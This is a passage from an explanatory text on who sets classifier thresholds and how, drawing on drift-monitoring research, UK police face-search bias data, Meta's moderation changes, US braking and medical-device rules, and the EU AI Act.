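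Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, build a monitoring system around a small supply of such labels. It first watches for signs of drift: whether new inputs look different inside the model, whether the model's average uncertainty has changed, and whether its calibration has slipped. From these signs, the system estimates what kind of drift is under way, which guides its choice of remedy and of how many labels to request. The signs don't prove that the error rate has risen, so the system also picks random cases from a recent window, obtains the correct answers and computes

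upper bound = error rate in the sample + margin for sample size

If the bound is below the designers' limit, the classifier keeps running, perhaps with an easy correction such as recalibration. If it is above the limit, the classifier abstains, people decide its cases, and the system prepares a stronger remedy, such as returning to an earlier version or retraining.

The margin is wide enough to cover repeated checks. A service that computed an ordinary 95% bound on fresh data every week would have up to a 93% chance of getting at least one wrong bound in a year. Lamaakal and colleagues prove that with their margin, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound at any check during the whole period stays below a level chosen in advance. The proof assumes nothing about how the world has changed, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the window, so labels that come only from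 complaints or alarms don't qualify. In tests on simulated streams, including tissue images from different hospitals, the system almost never kept running above its error limit, and it did better than retraining on a fixed schedule or adapting constantly.

The guarantee is weaker for rare dangers because it covers the average error over all cases, unless the designers define the loss differently. Suppose they count only misses and want them to stay below 0.1% of all cases. By the rule of three, they need labels for at least 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a single miss, and more to allow for repeated checks. If 1% of cases are dangerous, a classifier that misses 0.1% of all cases may be missing one dangerous case in ten. Labels also have to arrive in time. A reviewer can judge an uploaded image the same day, but a cancer that screening missed may take up to three years to become apparent,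 and by then the X-ray machine has probably had another update.

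## Who decides how large the margin is?

The people who choose a threshold are seldom affected by both kinds of error it produces. When the mammography software in Aberdeen needed new thresholds, its developer chose them from past cases. In live use, the women being screened would have experienced the missed cancers and needless recalls. The people on each side of such a choice can disagree sharply, as they did over how British police search for faces.

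### A stricter police search, reversed within weeks

To identify a suspect, UK police compare a photograph, often from a security camera, with about 19 million pictures of people detained at police stations. The software scores how similar each stored picture is and returns the best matches above a threshold. A miss is a search that fails to return the right person when their picture is in the database. A false alarm is a search that returns somebody when the right person isn't in the database. Police may then investigate that stranger, so a false alarm harms the stranger rather than the person in the photograph.

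The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among six groups. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own picture in the database and 3,914 without it.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
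|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False alarms, all groups | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| False alarms, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| False alarms, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| False alarms, Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| False alarms, Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
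| False alarms, white women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| False alarms, white men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) uses internal documents to describe what happened after police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

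The NPCC and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports that "over 99%" of people were found at the police setting. According to the laboratory's figures, that is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower and rules out 0.85. At 0.8, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database still returned somebody about one time in ten. The Home Office says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

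Wilding and Boffey also report that false alarms were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This ratio comes from the threshold of 0.8 and is very imprecise, because the white women's rate of 0.1% probably reflects a single false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces the ratio to 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.7, but widens the gap between the two groups from 10 percentage points to 57. Judged by the ratio alone, a lower threshold looks fairer, even though it exposes more people in every group to false suspicion.

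A very high threshold also creates a disparity. At 0.9 there were no false alarms, but the software found 99.0% of the Asian men in the database and only 83.0% of the Black men. If victims and offenders are often from the same community, Black victims would then be the least likely to see an offender identified.

### What the forces lost

The Home Office puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month, so the higher threshold would have removed a possible match from about 10,500 of them. The size of the loss depends on how many of those matches were correct, which can't be determined from the published figures.

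The fall from 56% to 14% in searches that returned a match could mean that the higher threshold removed mostly false matches or mostly correct ones. Suppose the right person is in the database in 150 of 1,000 searches. At least 410 of the 560 searches that returned a match at the lower threshold would then have been false, and the 140 that still did so at the higher threshold could include almost all of the correct ones. Suppose instead that the right person is in the database in 500 of the searches, but most of the photographs are blurred and give low scores. The higher threshold could then have lost about 360 correct identifications.

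The laboratory's test doesn't settle the choice between them either. Its photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, so the right person scored higher than they would in typical security footage. Its database was also about a hundred times smaller than the real one. If false alarms grew in proportion to the number of stored pictures, a rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. That is a crude assumption, because errors cluster on certain faces and the real database has a different mix of people. The forces could have answered the question by recording which leads ended in a confirmed identification.

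The choice of whom to search for also affects who comes under suspicion. The laboratory estimated what would happen if the people searched for had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women would make up about 1% of the searches, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would make up 9% of the falsely returned top candidates. White men would make up 69% of the searches and 29% of those candidates. The exact shares depend on the balanced test database, which the police don't have.

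The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer both look at each match from the software, and that officers must find other evidence before acting, so a false match alone should not lead to an accusation. The NPCC documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

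Later evidence makes the human check look weaker. The police inspectorate HMICFRS examined the searches at the Home Office's request. It found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches and didn't always log their searches, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a seller of face-comparison software. If forces don't record why someone became a suspect, the lack of reported wrongful arrests is only weak reassurance. CaraComp also gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned a possible match. That figure may include searches beyond the national database, so it may not be comparable with the earlier 56%.

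Better software might have reduced both errors. Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The current version was 5.9, but the Home Office bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. In November 2026, it announced plans for a law on police use of such technology and an independent body to enforce standards (*New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Home Office, 2026).

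### Meta chooses to miss more

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses classifiers to find posts that break its rules. A false alarm removes a legitimate post, and a miss leaves a harmful one up. In January 2025, Meta announced that its systems would need much more confidence before removing a post, and it left the higher threshold in place. For less severe violations, the systems would wait for a user to report the post. Automated searches would concentrate on serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud.

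Meta estimated at the time that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, openly accepted that, as a tradeoff, Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed both increases partly to more people sharing such posts, and the increase in violent and graphic content also to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

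The number of mistakes can halve without the classifier getting better. If Meta raised the threshold so that it removed 500 posts with 75 mistakes, instead of 1,000 posts with 150 mistakes, precision would stay at 85% and another 425 posts that broke the rules would remain online. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in ten implies precision of 80% to 90%, so precision may have improved, but the ranges are too broad to show how much.

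Outside critics expected far more harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in February 2025 that the changes could expose users to 277 million more harmful posts a year. The estimate assumes that Meta would stop nearly all proactive enforcement in the affected areas, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, criticised Meta in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily and called on it to assess their effect on human rights.

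Meta's own figures on harm are also hard to interpret. The company takes and labels the samples itself. It relaxed its rules on hateful conduct the same day it raised the threshold, so newly allowed posts no longer count as violations, however much they hurt the people they are about. An average over all views is also a poor measure of harm to a small group that receives most of the abuse.

### A braking rule with two kinds of test

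Uber chose its one-second delay in emergency braking privately. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has taken part of that decision away from carmakers for new cars and other light vehicles. Its 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, sets tests for the whole vehicle rather than a threshold for the classifier, so carmakers can choose any sensors and thresholds that let the vehicle pass.

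Some of the tests limit misses. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and, at lower speeds, must avoid pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. The system must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

Two other tests limit false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which can register as an obstacle on radar. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test. If a carmaker set the threshold so low that the car braked for everything, the car would pass the first group of tests but fail these.

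The car has to stop for real obstacles across a range of speeds and conditions, but it has to ignore only two harmless scenes. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 5.5 mph, close to the slowdown Daimler described for most false activations in its trucks. A car could therefore pass both tests and still brake briefly for shadows or bridges. NHTSA can order a recall for that under its general powers over defects, but only after the cars are on the road.

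The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule and sued in January 2025. It argued that avoiding contact at up to 62 mph is practically impossible with available technology. It said cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect, and other vehicles would run into them from behind. NHTSA replied that existing hardware can meet the standard and that carmakers had until September 2029 to improve their systems. The agency estimated that the rule would save about 360 lives a year.

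Neither side has measured how many extra false activations the stricter standard would cause, which is the most important quantity here. If the rule saves 360 lives a year, the added false braking would have to kill about one person a day to cancel the benefit, and investigations of false braking have recorded nothing close to that rate. But those investigations cover current systems, which aren't tuned to stop at 62 mph. NHTSA's proposal of November 2026 would move the deadline to September 2031. The proposal also requests data on false braking, which suggests that the regulator considers the question open.

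### Changing a threshold after approval

A medical device maker in the United States can't freely change a threshold once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared its product. It needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and moving the threshold changes both error rates. This requirement protects patients from careless changes but delays even the necessary ones. After an update like the one in Aberdeen, a clinic might have to choose between three times as many recalls and switching the software off.

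In December 2022, Congress created a way around the delay, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software two years later. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and the risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Any change outside the plan goes through the ordinary process.

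A plan for a mammography tool might require the manufacturer to collect recent images with known outcomes whenever a hospital updates its X-ray machines, and to find the threshold that restores a sensitivity of 90%. The manufacturer could release the new threshold only if the 95% lower confidence limit on sensitivity is above 85% and specificity has fallen by no more than one percentage point. Checking this would take images of well over a hundred cancers, by the rough standards of the previous section, so the plan would also have to state what the hospital does while it waits for the new threshold.

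The manufacturer thus commits to a rule before it knows whether the result will suit it. The NPCC had no such rule in 2024. If it had decided in advance what loss of confirmed identifications would justify returning to the lower threshold, the forces would have had to report that loss instead of a count of leads.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't set thresholds. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, which include software that identifies people remotely by their faces. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how the system performs for particular groups of people.

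The choice of measures can make a system look better than it is. The British software's sensitivity is indeed "over 99%", but a buyer who read only that figure would learn nothing about false alarms. The instructions also go to the organisation that uses the system, not to the people whose faces it compares.

The Act also requires human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. For remote face identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although a country can exempt its police and border authorities by law if it considers the requirement disproportionate. A second check adds less than the first if both people see the same blurred picture and have been told that the computer found a match.

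These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Act doesn't bind British police.

### One threshold for everyone, or several?

The simplest response to unequal error rates is to give each group its own threshold. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women and all Asian people, 0.8 for Black men and 0.75 for white people would have kept false alarms at or below 3.2% in every group and found at least 98.0% of the people who were in the database. A single threshold of 0.8 finds about as many, but its false alarm rates range from zero to 9.9% across groups. A single threshold of 0.85 keeps the rate at or below 1.2% in every group but finds only 95.3% of Black men. These figures somewhat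 overstate how well separate thresholds work, because the thresholds were chosen using the same data, with only about 50 volunteers in some groups.

Supporters of separate thresholds can point out that the same score is stronger evidence for some groups than for others. If the right person is in the database in half of all searches, then at a threshold of 0.75 a returned match is correct about 97% of the time for white women and 72% of the time for Black women. The cost-based threshold applies to calibrated probabilities, and these scores would have to be converted into probabilities separately for each group. A single probability threshold would then mean a different score threshold for each group.

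Opponents of separate thresholds for each group object that two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their race or sex. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. It can also be hard to decide which group someone belongs to. Police can't ask the person in a security photograph, but they could use the ethnicity recorded with the stored picture, since most false matches are of the same ethnicity as the person they are searching for. People of mixed ethnicity fit none of the laboratory's groups. Age matters too. At a threshold of 0.8, the false alarm rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41. But each added trait leaves less data for setting each threshold.

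Using the same probability threshold for every group doesn't guarantee equal error rates. If people from one group are more often in the database because police have arrested more of them, a match with a given score is more likely to be correct for that group. The same probability threshold then corresponds to a lower score threshold for them, which causes more false alarms among those who aren't the person sought. The designer has to choose between equal probability thresholds and equal error rates.

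Separate thresholds seem most justified where the groups' scores differ because of a fault in the software, as they do here. Even then, they are a temporary fix until the system can be replaced. An algorithm with small gaps between groups at every usable threshold would avoid both the legal objection and the need to sort faces by race.

### Should the threshold be public?

The owners of these systems disclose very different things:

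| | Who chose | On what evidence | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK police search | Police chiefs | An official laboratory test, then complaints about lost leads | Error rates at five thresholds, but not which one is in use |
| Meta's moderation | The company | Its own estimates of mistakes | Averages that the company publishes |
| Emergency braking | The regulator sets the tests, carmakers the thresholds | Track tests and public comments | The tests and the pass marks |
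| US medical devices | The manufacturer, with FDA authorisation | Clinical test data | A summary |

The argument for secrecy is that people will use what they learn to evade the classifiers. A spammer who knows how confident Meta's classifier must be to block a post can try small changes until one gets through. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for hiding the safeguard in Fable 5, but later stopped hiding it.

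That reason is much weaker in the police case. A burglar can't run searches on the police database, so knowing that the threshold is 0.8 instead of 0.85 is of no practical use, and covering one's face works at either setting. But the false alarm rate for a Black woman ranges from 1.2% at the laboratory's 0.85 threshold to 71.6% at 0.7, so the published table is of little use to her unless she knows which threshold the police use.

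Secrecy also kept the information from people whose job was to check the system. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), first heard of the bias in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. William Webster, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, told Wilding and Boffey that meaningful oversight requires prompt publication of such research.

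Even when people try to get past a system, its operator can publish error rates by group and show the threshold only to a regulator. An attacker learns little from knowing that a filter misses 3% of harmful posts. This compromise works only if the regulator has enough staff and expertise to notice a bad threshold, and if someone tells the regulator when the threshold changes.

### Discretion or a fixed rule?

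Some discretion is hard to avoid. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores vary with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold to the kind of photograph they have. The stakes also vary. In the search for a kidnapped child, officers might reasonably check 50 false matches to find one correct one. Few people would accept that ratio in the search for a stolen bicycle, but a fixed threshold would apply to both.

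Operators sometimes use their freedom to be more careful. Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by with cameras, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A rule that guaranteed only a minimum standard would not have required the pause.

Operators who can choose the margin tend to set it to reduce the errors they notice. A police force notices at once when it loses a lead, and its officers complain. Someone who comes under suspicion because of a false match isn't at the meeting where police chiefs discuss the threshold, and may never learn that a computer was involved. The speed of the reversal in 2024 suggests that the complaints carried more weight than the test results, although the documents also show that the NPCC knew how the change would affect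 the bias.

Live face recognition has something closer to a fixed rule. The laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64 for the algorithm that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. This threshold isn't comparable with scores from the other software. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office adopted this value and that the Metropolitan Police has used it since July 2024. Forces can still lower it without asking a judge. Even a careful setting doesn't prevent every error. Wilding and Boffey describe how police detained Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him.

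Discretion can also be limited without setting one threshold for every search. Police could use a strict threshold by default and lower it for a serious crime, provided that a senior officer outside the investigation approves the change and someone records what became of each match. After a year, these records would show how many correct identifications the stricter threshold misses. Many forces would currently find this hard to do. In August 2026, the ICO published audits of five forces that use face recognition and made 107 recommendations, including some on checks for accuracy and bias. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the forces accepted all of them at least in part.
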